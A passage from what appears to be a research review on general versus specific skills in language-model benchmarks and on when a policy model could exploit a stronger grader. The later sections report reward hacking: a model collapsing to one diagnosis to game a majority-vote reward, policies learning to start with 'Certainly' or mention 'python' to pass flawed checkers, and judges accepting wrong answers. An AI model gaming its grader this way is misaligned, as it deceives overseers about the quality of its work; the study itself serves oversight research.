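Zhang and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had created the common ranking. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the models by how well each predicted Wikipedia articles, questions from a technical forum and abstracts of research papers, all written after the models came out. Among base models, this ranking had a mean tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. A base model's ability to predict ordinary text therefore already indicated how well it would do on the benchmarks once fine-tuned. The mean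 tau was only 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions. They expected this because such training tends to improve benchmark scores but worsen the prediction of ordinary text.

### Size, noise and the choice of tasks

Much of the agreement after fine-tuning comes from the wide range of model sizes. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the mean tau from 0.19 to only 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs in opposite orders on average. For models with 9 to 10 billion parameters, it raised the mean tau from 0.15 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues expected agreement to be lower within a narrow size range, because potential closely follows training compute. They give the same explanation for the Yi models, which all used similar amounts of training compute.

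Similar models may differ so little in potential that noise determines much of their order, or they may really differ in what they can learn. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. Either way, the single factor is much less informative about a policy and a grader of similar size than the 86% suggests.

The Pythia results complicate the explanation based on preparation. Pythia's developers trained all eight models on the same data, so none could have had more exposure to the test tasks than another. If preparation explained the disagreement between benchmarks, the benchmarks should have agreed fairly well on these models even before fine-tuning, but the mean tau was only 0.25. Many small models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test until they learn its format, and luck strongly affects the order of models that score near chance. Fine-tuning probably raised the more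 capable models above chance, which revealed their true order. Part of the residual variance that disappeared was therefore likely due to noise or trouble with the format rather than differences in preparation.

The first component's share can also rise without any loss of specific skill. Suppose the general factor has a variance of 70 and everything else has a variance of 30. Shrinking the 30 to 11.4 raises the factor's share to 86%. Increasing the 70 to 184 while the 30 stays the same has the same effect, and this would happen if fine-tuning helped strong models more than weak ones. The published shares do not show how much each change contributed.

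The benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks. Only two of the 24 require a model to write out an answer, and most of the others are multiple-choice. None tests programming, tool use or work on very long texts, where the leftover skills of recent models seem most important. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. They dropped a sixth because its ranking of models correlated negatively with 23 others, which they attributed to an odd prompt. These exclusions are defensible, but they favour tasks on which fine-tuning helps and rankings agree.

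The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and none is commercial. "Potential" also has an unusual meaning here, because each result comes from a separate copy of the model trained on one benchmark. Nobody showed that a single copy could reach all 24 scores at once.

Even with these limits, the experiment counts against a purely contingent explanation. If every skill needed unrelated work, the same brief practice on each task should not have produced nearly the same ranking of models each time. But the experiment does not show that there is a single underlying ability. A larger model with more training data might have acquired more of Thomson's elements, or developed abilities that help one another more, and in either case compute would also predict potential.

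### Reinforcement learning at test time

Fine-tuning on practice examples requires a suitable set, and the choice of set can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 reasoning examples from each of four collections. The model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

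Wang and Heckel replaced the practice examples with reinforcement learning on the benchmark, in two stages. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. Then it writes 32 answers to each of the remaining questions, and the training rewards those that match the most common answer. The second stage doesn't use the correct answers. The choice of first question changed the model's MATH500 score by less than one point. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH500 questions, the models scored almost the same on the other half.

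Like fine-tuning, the method made model rankings more similar across benchmarks. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests with different formats, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method also greatly reduced the gap between base models and versions that other researchers had trained specially for reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the specially trained versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but this lead almost vanished after the two stages. On MATH500, a smaller Llama base model scored 0.6% before the two stages and 40.5% after, while its specially trained version scored 50.0% before and 46.3% after.

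Wang and Heckel interpret these results as evidence that much of the reported progress in reasoning is familiarity with the task. The comparison is imperfect because many of the earlier scores come from other papers with different test settings. Their method is also a form of reinforcement learning, similar to the training that produced some of the special versions. So the results may show that base models can easily gain the same real reasoning skill, not just familiarity with the task.

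At least one difference remained after all the models had practised. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the answers of a much stronger model, was still ahead. So some specialised training seems to change what a model can achieve, and its potential may not depend on its original training compute alone.

In a test on medical cases, a small Qwen model was trained with the second stage alone, without the initial question. It learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, whatever the patient's symptoms. Its accuracy was 25%, which is chance level with four possible diagnoses. This is a grader exploit, because the grader was a vote among the model's own answers, which rewards agreement, and identical answers always agree. The model therefore did not need to be more capable than the grader to exploit it. Wang and Heckel also warn that majority voting suits programming tasks poorly,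 and they have not tried the method on tasks that require many steps with tools.

### Potential and released performance

Both experiments distinguish a model's performance as released from its potential, meaning how well it could perform after further training. Potential may be nearly one-dimensional across models of very different sizes, at least on short questions with definite answers. Performance as released has more dimensions because developers prepare their models for different things. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing potential when choosing a model to adapt, and testing a model directly when judging whether it is ready to use.

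Developers normally use a grader as released, or finish training it before they start training the policy. The policy then practises the tasks on which the grader scores it, often for thousands of attempts, so it can gain an advantage at those tasks even if the two models have the same potential. The Llama pair shows how large this advantage can be. Before extra practice, the specially trained version led its base model by 49 points on MATH500, but the gap was only 6 points once both had practised. A developer who compared their potential would call the models nearly equal, but before that practice the base model would have been very bad at checking the other's work by solving the problems itself.

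General scores taken before training can therefore understate the policy–grader gap on the trained task. Fine-tuning the grader on the same kind of task might narrow the gap. But Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not make it easy for customers to fine-tune their models. A developer who uses one of these models as a grader may have to test the released version on the task it will judge.

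## What remains once the general factor is removed?

A general factor that explains most of the variance in a benchmark's scores can still leave sizeable residuals. Because variance is in squared units, a factor that explains 75% of it leaves a residual standard deviation of √0.25, or half, of the benchmark's total standard deviation. At 90%, the residual standard deviation is √0.10, or about a third, of the total.

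When two models have the same general level, the difference between their scores comes entirely from their residuals. If the residuals are independent, that difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single residual. The table gives these standard deviations for a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average in Ilić and Gignac's data. The last column excludes the variance due to chance in the selection of questions, which was roughly 9% of the total on their tests.

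| Share explained by the general factor | Residual standard deviation | Typical gap between two equal models | Typical gap without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 points | 20 points | 18 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 14 points | 11 points |
| 90% | 6 points | 9 points | 3 points |

Removing chance would leave most of the gap at 75% but eliminate most of it at 90%. The last column is an upper limit on residual skill because it still includes the effects of memorised questions and of trouble with a benchmark's answer format.

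### Strengths that span several benchmarks

A strength that appears on several benchmarks is unlikely to be luck with the questions on one of them. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis may be an example. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tasks: simulated office work (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33). Its largest negative weights are on a video test (−0.35), a visual reasoning test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

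The five models at the agentic end are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The other end has GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. GPT-5 is far stronger than GPT-4o-mini but is at the same end, so this component is not a second measure of general strength. Epoch AI attributes the component to Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding.

The contrast with mathematics and vision comes partly from the method. The first component's weights are all positive, so the second component, which is orthogonal to it, must have both positive and negative weights. Negative weights would appear even if some models were unusually good at agentic tasks and average at everything else, so the signs do not show that agentic skill comes at the expense of mathematics.

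The component is also only slightly larger than those in random tables of the same shape. Epoch AI filled in missing values in its table using each model's nearest neighbours, so if a Claude model's neighbours were mostly other Claude models, this would have made the family look more uniform than it is. The second factor in BenchPress also had mostly Claude models at one end, which gives the finding some support.

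Maimon and colleagues report far more structure. Their eight factors are:

- everyday language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another)
- reading and summarising long documents
- truthful instruction-following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgment
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Tasks of the same type can belong to different factors. MNLI and QNLI both test entailment, but MNLI has a loading of 0.82 on everyday language understanding and QNLI has one of 0.92 on fine-grained entailment.

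Maimon and colleagues did not remove a general factor before extracting their eight factors, and rotation spread the general dimension across them. The eight factors are therefore not kinds of residual skill. Together they explain at least 62% of the variance on every task, but much of that could be general ability.

The factors also differ greatly in strength. Eight tasks have loadings of about 0.8 or more on the long-document factor. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgment factor is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14% of the variance on the task it fits best.

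Some of the factors may partly reflect grader bias. Maimon and colleagues used one language model, DeepSeek-R1, to score the 19 tasks that require written answers. If its scores were biased toward the style of certain models, those models would score higher on many of these tasks, and factor analysis could not distinguish that bias from a shared skill.

### One general factor and six specific ones

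The bifactor model directly separates general skill from specific skills. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested it against five other structures in *AI Cartography*, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The leaderboard had six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and MuSR (reasoning that combines several pieces of information without strict logic).

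The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyse together. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the models' answers, and repeated the process 400 times. In each round they also shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the structures, to measure how much of the fit depended on the real grouping.

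The first two columns of numbers below give the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column gives accuracy on held-out answers, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Structure | Fit | Fit after shuffling | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
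| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The bifactor model predicts held-out answers better than a single factor does, so the residual contains some information that generalizes beyond the fitted data. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, predict equally well, even though they reproduce the correlations very badly. Without a general factor, each benchmark's factor captures a language model's general level as well as its specific skill. The gain over a single factor therefore comes from knowing how a language model does on the particular benchmark. Unlike the six-factor model, the bifactor model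 divides that performance into general and specific parts.

The most flexible structure fits best but has a much lower AUC than the plain bifactor model, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues treat the flexible structure as a check on the others and prefer the plain bifactor model.

Shuffling the questions across benchmarks reduces the bifactor model's fit from 0.84 to 0.80, which is still better than the single factor's 0.76. So only about half of the bifactor model's advantage depends on grouping the questions by benchmark. Some of the rest comes from the model's flexibility, but some may reflect real structure, since a shuffled group still contains a few questions from the same benchmark and skills can cut across benchmarks.

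### Which specific factors are repeatable

Hardy and colleagues also estimated each factor's reliability, roughly the share of its variance that would reappear with another set of questions. The first column below comes from the structure with six unrelated factors, each of which still includes general ability. The second comes from the bifactor model, which removes general ability from the six factors.

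| Benchmark | General ability included | General ability removed |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Instruction-following and hard mathematics scores keep most of their reliability after the general factor is removed, which is the clearest evidence here that some residuals are repeatable. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard lose more than half of theirs, so scores on their questions were correlated mostly because they all reflected general ability. GPQA had low reliability even before the removal. Its average score was 30%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so many of these models were probably guessing.

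The low figures do not mean that the full benchmarks lack specific skill, because each estimate used only a small set of questions. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test m times as long as one with reliability r:

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.29 and ten times as many questions, the formula gives 2.9/3.61, or 0.80. It assumes that the added questions draw on the same specific skill as the original ones. That is plausible for IFEval but doubtful for BIG-Bench Hard, because it mixes 23 kinds of task.

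Even the bifactor model left some pairs of questions correlated. Hardy and colleagues show how an unmeasured trait can cause this. Suppose models differ in a trait z, such as how well they cope with an answer format, and question a depends on it with strength b_a. If the factor model leaves z out, questions a and b keep a residual covariance of

b_a × b_b × σ_z²,

where σ_z² is the variance of the trait. With strengths of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.25, even if the two questions have no subject matter in common. A leftover correlation therefore shows that the factor model is incomplete, but does not identify the missing trait as a skill.

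### Size, contributor and training

In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues divide the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. About 40% is linked to model size, and about 9% to the combination of which account submitted the model and whether the model and its base are still available. These are shares of the total variation, not of the residual. The 40% includes differences between benchmarks in how steeply scores rise with size, so it overlaps with the other shares and cannot be added to them.

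Benchmark difficulty is the largest single source of variation in scores, at 43% when the analysis leaves out model size, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same benchmark. Of the remaining 57%, a little under half comes from architecture, contributor and type of training affecting all six benchmarks alike. About a quarter comes from the same three influences affecting benchmarks differently, for example when one contributor's models do especially well at mathematics. The last quarter is unexplained.

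That second quarter is a rough measure of specific strengths that related models share. Hardy and colleagues warn that the estimates for complex combinations rest on sparse data. Near-copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, so some of this quarter may reflect shared luck on particular questions rather than shared strengths.

The specific factors respond to training differently from the general one. After adjusting for training type and contributor, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05 units but lowers the instruction-following factor by only 0.08. Models that use a chat template, a conversation format that usually accompanies instruction training, score 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor and 0.22 lower on the general factor. On this leaderboard, a developer's training choices could therefore give a model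 a large specific advantage without making it generally stronger.

The same models score 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction training may impair the looser reasoning that MuSR requires. The estimate varied a lot between samples of questions, and it comes from comparing existing models, so other differences between them could explain it. Only the MMLU-Pro specific factor clearly grew with model size, by 0.52 units. Larger models seem to have more factual knowledge than their general level predicts.

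At the top of the leaderboard, the general factor gives a very different ranking from the published average. Of the roughly 43 models in the published top 1%, only one stayed there when Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, but about 90% of the top tenth kept their place in that group. The best models have similar general levels, so their published order depends heavily on residuals. Some of the change in ranking may come from the statistical adjustments for model size and contributor.

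### Skills hidden inside a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so a large difference in a narrow skill can have little effect on it. Suppose 25 of the 500 questions on a reasoning benchmark require calculations with dates. Two models do equally well on the other 475, but one answers 80% of the date questions correctly and the other only 40%. Their benchmark scores differ by just 2 points, which is less than the standard error of either score (about 2.2 points at 60% accuracy).

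Factor analysis of benchmark scores would not find this skill either. If accuracy on the date questions had a standard deviation of 20 points among equally strong models, it would add a standard deviation of 1 point to the benchmark score. That is 0.25% of the variance on a benchmark with a total standard deviation of 20 points. Opposite strengths can also cancel, so two models with different skills can have identical scores.

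Dividing a benchmark by subject does not always reveal more than the overall score. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. The correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

Noise accounts for much of the gap between 0.916 and 1. The median subject has 173 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points at 60% accuracy. If the models' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, two subjects that measure the same ability would correlate at only about 0.94. For most pairs of subjects, separate skills can therefore explain little of the gap. Noise of this size doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.489, which could come from a real difference in knowledge or from a subject so hard that most models guess.

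The choice of models also affects what remains. Xie and colleagues report that about 98% of the models they studied are community variants of a few base models, and that sizes run from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. The wide range of sizes strengthens the general factor, and the shared origins leave fewer kinds of specialized model to find.

Analysing individual questions avoids the averaging. The simplest model of this kind, the Rasch model, takes the logit of the chance of a correct answer to be the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. The stronger of two models is then more likely to be right on every question. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, replace this with

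logit(P) = α_i + u_i · φ_j,

where u_i is a list of model i's skills and φ_j describes how much question j draws on each. They calculate φ_j from the wording of the question, which lets them make predictions for new questions. Now the order of two models can change from one question to the next.

Shang and colleagues fitted the model separately to 11 sets of questions, using 80% of each set for fitting and the rest for testing. For each test question, they measured how well the model's predictions separated the language models that answered correctly from those that did not. It consistently beat both a Rasch-type model and predictions based on each language model's average accuracy, which suggests that a single benchmark can contain several dimensions.

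That conclusion needs some caution because Shang and colleagues summarise each set by the 90th percentile of accuracy across its questions. A method whose accuracy varied more between questions could do better on this measure without being better on average. Their results also transferred unevenly. When they trained on one set of questions and tested on another, their predictions of which questions a given model would get right were often close to chance.

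### Describing the questions instead of the models

The skills that factor analysis finds depend on the sample of models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, understanding of other minds, and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on.

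To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand, and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences.

Unlike a benchmark score, a model's ability score does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. The Llama model averaged 62% accuracy on the selected questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower this average to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3.

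The list of abilities, called a profile, can then explain particular failures. Zhou and colleagues describe a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. Its average ability is higher than the average demand, so comparing averages would have predicted success.

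Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning, abstraction and social understanding were higher in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Different abilities can therefore improve for different reasons. The ratings also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than methods that used the text of the questions directly.

These results don't show that models have 18 independent abilities. Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance, and the mostly low or moderate correlations they found are between the demands of questions, not between the abilities of models. Each model could still have similar levels of ability on all 18 scales, in which case a general factor would explain most of the differences between models.

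### Separating skill from noise

Rerunning a model on the same questions removes only the randomness in its answers. Its score may still be higher or lower because of which questions were chosen, or higher because it saw them in training.

New questions of the same kind provide a stronger test. An analyst must first estimate each model's general level from other benchmarks only, because including this one would count part of its residual as general ability. The analyst can then calculate each model's residuals on the old and new questions and correlate them across models. If specific skill has variance S and noise has variance N on each set, the expected correlation is S/(S + N). A correlation of 0.6 would mean that 60% of the residual variance on a set of that length is repeatable.

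The new questions should also be written after the models were trained, so that none could have memorised them. Changing the format helps separate skill in the subject from familiarity with one way of asking. An advantage that comes from practice on similar tasks would still appear in all these tests.

A skill that belongs to a whole domain should also help predict scores on other benchmarks in that domain, but the improvement can be small. Suppose two coding benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. That factor alone would make them correlate at 0.64, but a shared coding skill raises the correlation to 0.74. Their residuals then correlate at (0.74 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or 0.28. The general factor explains 64% of the variance in the second benchmark, and adding the residual from the first raises this only to 67%. A skill that only one task requires would not improve the prediction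 at all.

These tests are more convincing when they hold out whole families of models, because fitting on a near-copy of a held-out model can make its residual easy to predict, whether or not that residual reflects skill.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The published numbers range from one to eighteen, but they do not count the same thing.

| Analysis | Number | Where the number comes from |
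|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1, and a borderline second | Comparison with random tables |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 2 | Lowest error on hidden scores |
| Kearns | 5 | Comparison with random tables |
| Maimon and colleagues | 8 | Eigenvalues above 1 and an 85% threshold |
| Hardy and colleagues | 1 general and 6 specific | One specific factor for each benchmark, set in advance |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 | Scales designed in advance |

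The number of factors depends on how the analyst describes them, even when the data are identical. Suppose three mathematics tests correlate with one another at 0.80, three reading tests do the same, and every mathematics test correlates with every reading test at 0.64. A bifactor model can reproduce these correlations with three factors: a general factor on which all six tests load at 0.8, and one specific factor for each subject, on which that subject's tests load at 0.4. Two tests in the same subject then correlate at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

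Two factors also reproduce the correlations. The first is general, with loadings of 0.85, and the second contrasts the subjects, with loadings of 0.28 for mathematics and −0.28 for reading. Rotating them gives a mathematics factor and a reading factor, with each test loading 0.8 on its own subject's factor and 0.4 on the other. The general factor seems to disappear after rotation, although the correlations are the same. Maimon and colleagues rotated their factors, which is one reason their eight factors and Epoch AI's single factor are less contradictory than they look.

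The studies also used different data. Maimon and colleagues included sentiment, summarisation, bias and legal tasks, which give models more ways to differ than a table of mostly mathematics, science and coding tasks. Sample size matters too. Kearns had enough models to detect small factors, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos had too few scores to support more than two factors.

Sparse data can leave the number of abilities undecided. One extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It uses a table of scores for both models and people, with only 6% of the cells filled. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. They agreed on four only after the analysis assumed that experts do at least as well as non-experts on every skill and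 that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. The four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did, but people and models have very different strengths, so part of that gain may not apply to comparisons between models. The question-answering ability may also depend heavily on the age of the tests that define it, since no current leading model has taken them.

All the analyses of benchmark scores are also limited because a skill can form a common factor only if several benchmarks draw on it. If only one benchmark tests spreadsheet work, the analysis puts spreadsheet skill into that benchmark's uniqueness, along with the noise. Adding two more spreadsheet benchmarks could make the same skill a new factor, even if the models stayed the same. The number of factors is therefore weak evidence of how many narrow skills a policy could have that its grader lacks.

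## When could leftover skill let a policy exploit a stronger grader?

The chance that a policy beats a generally stronger grader on at least one skill depends on the grader's general lead, the size of the residuals, and the number of skills on which the policy could be ahead.

### The gap on a single skill

With one general factor, the ability of model m on skill i is

a_mi = λ_i g_m + r_mi,

where g_m is the model's general level, λ_i is the skill's loading and r_mi is the model's residual. Subtracting the grader, G, from the policy, P, gives the policy–grader gap on that skill:

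a_Pi − a_Gi = λ_i(g_P − g_G) + (r_Pi − r_Gi).

Comparing general scores measures only the first term. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) presents a theory of how weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The theory leaves out residuals, so a model's skill in an oversight task depends only on its general ability. Skill rises in a straight line between a floor, where the model cannot do the task, and a ceiling, where more ability makes no difference.

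To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose every skill has a standard deviation of 1 across models, and the general factor explains 75% of its variance. Each skill's loading on the general factor is then √0.75, or 0.87, and its residual variance is 0.25. If the grader's general level is one standard deviation above the policy's, the grader's expected lead is 0.87 on every skill. If the two models' residuals are independent, the difference between them has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The policy leads on a given skill when its residual exceeds the grader's by more than 0.87, which happens about 11% of the time.

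If there are twenty skills with independent residuals, the chance that the policy leads on none of them is 0.89^20, or about 10%, so it leads on at least one about 90% of the time. On its best skill relative to the grader, it is ahead by 0.45 standard deviations on average, even though the grader's average lead across all twenty is 0.87.

If the policy's and grader's residuals correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the two were trained on similar data, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The policy then leads on a given skill about 4% of the time and on at least one of the twenty about 57% of the time.

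| Grader's general lead | One skill, independent residuals | At least one of 20 | One skill, residuals correlate at 0.5 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 27% | Over 99% | 19% | 99% |
| 1 standard deviation | 11% | 90% | 4% | 57% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.7% | 13% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If luck with the questions accounts for 9% of the total variance, roughly as in Ilić and Gignac's data, the variance of residual skill is only 0.16. With independent residuals and a lead of one standard deviation, the policy's chances then fall to 6% for one skill and 73% for at least one of twenty.

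Residuals may also be correlated across skills. If the twenty skills form four groups, and a model has the same residual on every skill in a group, the policy has only four independent chances to lead, and the 90% falls to 37%. The result also depends on the number of skills, and twenty is an arbitrary choice.

Practice also raises the policy's residual on the trained skill, while a frozen grader's stays the same. In the illustration, an improvement of 0.87 standard deviations would close the expected gap. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 17 points.

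### Optimisation and rare errors

In the twenty-skill illustration, one skill's residual is 0.25/20, or 1.25%, of the total variance, so a factor analysis would probably miss it. But if a wrong answer reliably gets a high score, it can come to dominate the policy's output during training, even if it was rare at first.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several forms of it. In regressional Goodhart, the score is an imperfect measure of quality, so part of the highest-scoring answer's score usually comes from error. In extremal Goodhart, the score stops tracking quality on unusual answers, so it may look reliable until optimisation is strong enough to reach them.

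The harm depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals true quality plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If quality is also normal and errors make up a tenth of the score's variance, on average a tenth of the winning answer's score advantage is error and the rest is real quality, so choosing from more candidates still produces better answers. But if the errors have a much heavier tail than quality, higher scores can go with lower quality among the top answers.

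Suppose a grader is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000 and overrates the other one by ten standard deviations of quality. On random answers, its scores correlate at 0.95 with true quality. If the policy submits the best-scoring of ten candidates, there is a 1% chance that an overrated answer is among them. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and when an overrated answer is present, it will almost always get the top score.

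When the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, adding candidates has a much milder effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the expected overstatement in the winning score is at most √(2v ln K), where v bounds the spread of the errors and K is the number of candidates. With v = 1, this limit is 2.1 for 10 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000.

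Training can move a policy further than choosing among random answers can, because it changes the policy itself. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents everything a policy could do as a shape with flat faces, and each reward increases in its own direction through the shape. At first, moving in the direction that raises the grader's reward fastest may also raise the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face to keep raising the grader's reward, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimisation leads to more of these turns.

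In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added different errors to a correct checker for sums of decimal numbers to test their effects. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training, because a policy cannot learn to produce an error that occurs at random. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", models learned to start with the word and their accuracy stopped improving. With "python", they learned to write code they could not run, followed by arbitrary numbers.

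*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% without errors. It concludes that the outcome of training depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

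### Which flaws training finds first

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics with language-model judges that accept certain kinds of meaningless answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two. In a training step with 256 answers, a pattern that makes up 2% of the answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times, compared with 1.2 times for a pattern that makes up 0.5% of the answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time.

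In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product, which was the easiest to reach. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. In six runs across the study, the policy later began exploiting a second pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first.

The result also depended heavily on how often the policy produced the 14 patterns at the start. The original policy produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning. Policies without this fine-tuning did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

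Exploitation occurred only on questions that were hard for the policy. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and if only one earns a reward, that reward counts seven times as much as it would if seven answers earned it. A meaningless answer that earns a reward therefore has a larger effect when the policy rarely solves the question honestly, which is how lack of skill at the task contributed to exploitation in this case.

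### Relative skill is neither necessary nor sufficient

A policy can exploit a grader without being better than it at the task, because the grader may not use all its ability. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters trained on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. As the policy, it had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and it got only about 20% right. As the judge, it saw the question and the answer but no reference solution. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

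The judge could have caught most of these errors. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. A judge that works independently and requires an exact match accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, so its skill at the task matters much more.

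*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared how the policy–grader gap and the judge's own ability affect how soon hacking begins. The experiment trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, in 12 pairings with different judges. It measured the gap as the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones minus the policy's accuracy, both on a logit scale. A 3-billion-parameter judge with a gap of 2.40 began accepting many more wrong answers 2.6 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge with a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined the timing, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long.

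The final level of exploitation had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ability and −0.30 with the gap. Twelve pairings, with two to four runs each, are too few to establish that the judge's ability matters more. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the results provide little evidence about clearly weaker judges. With the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers accepted by judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters rose 37%, 67% or 85% of the way from its starting level to 100%, depending on the judge's family. Differences in residual judging skill could explain this, but so could differences in general ability between models of the same size.

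Other evidence suggests the gap does matter when the policy is stronger than the grader. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a policy quickly learned to exploit a frozen, weaker judge, and that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Part of that difference may be due to question difficulty, because a strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions.

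An advantage in skill is not enough for an exploit either. A policy may be much better than its grader at calculus, but a grader with the answer key only has to recognise the correct result. Even without a key, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. The policy must also produce the exploit, and the tests on unprepared policies showed that this may not happen within a given amount of training.

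### Blind spots that policy and judge share

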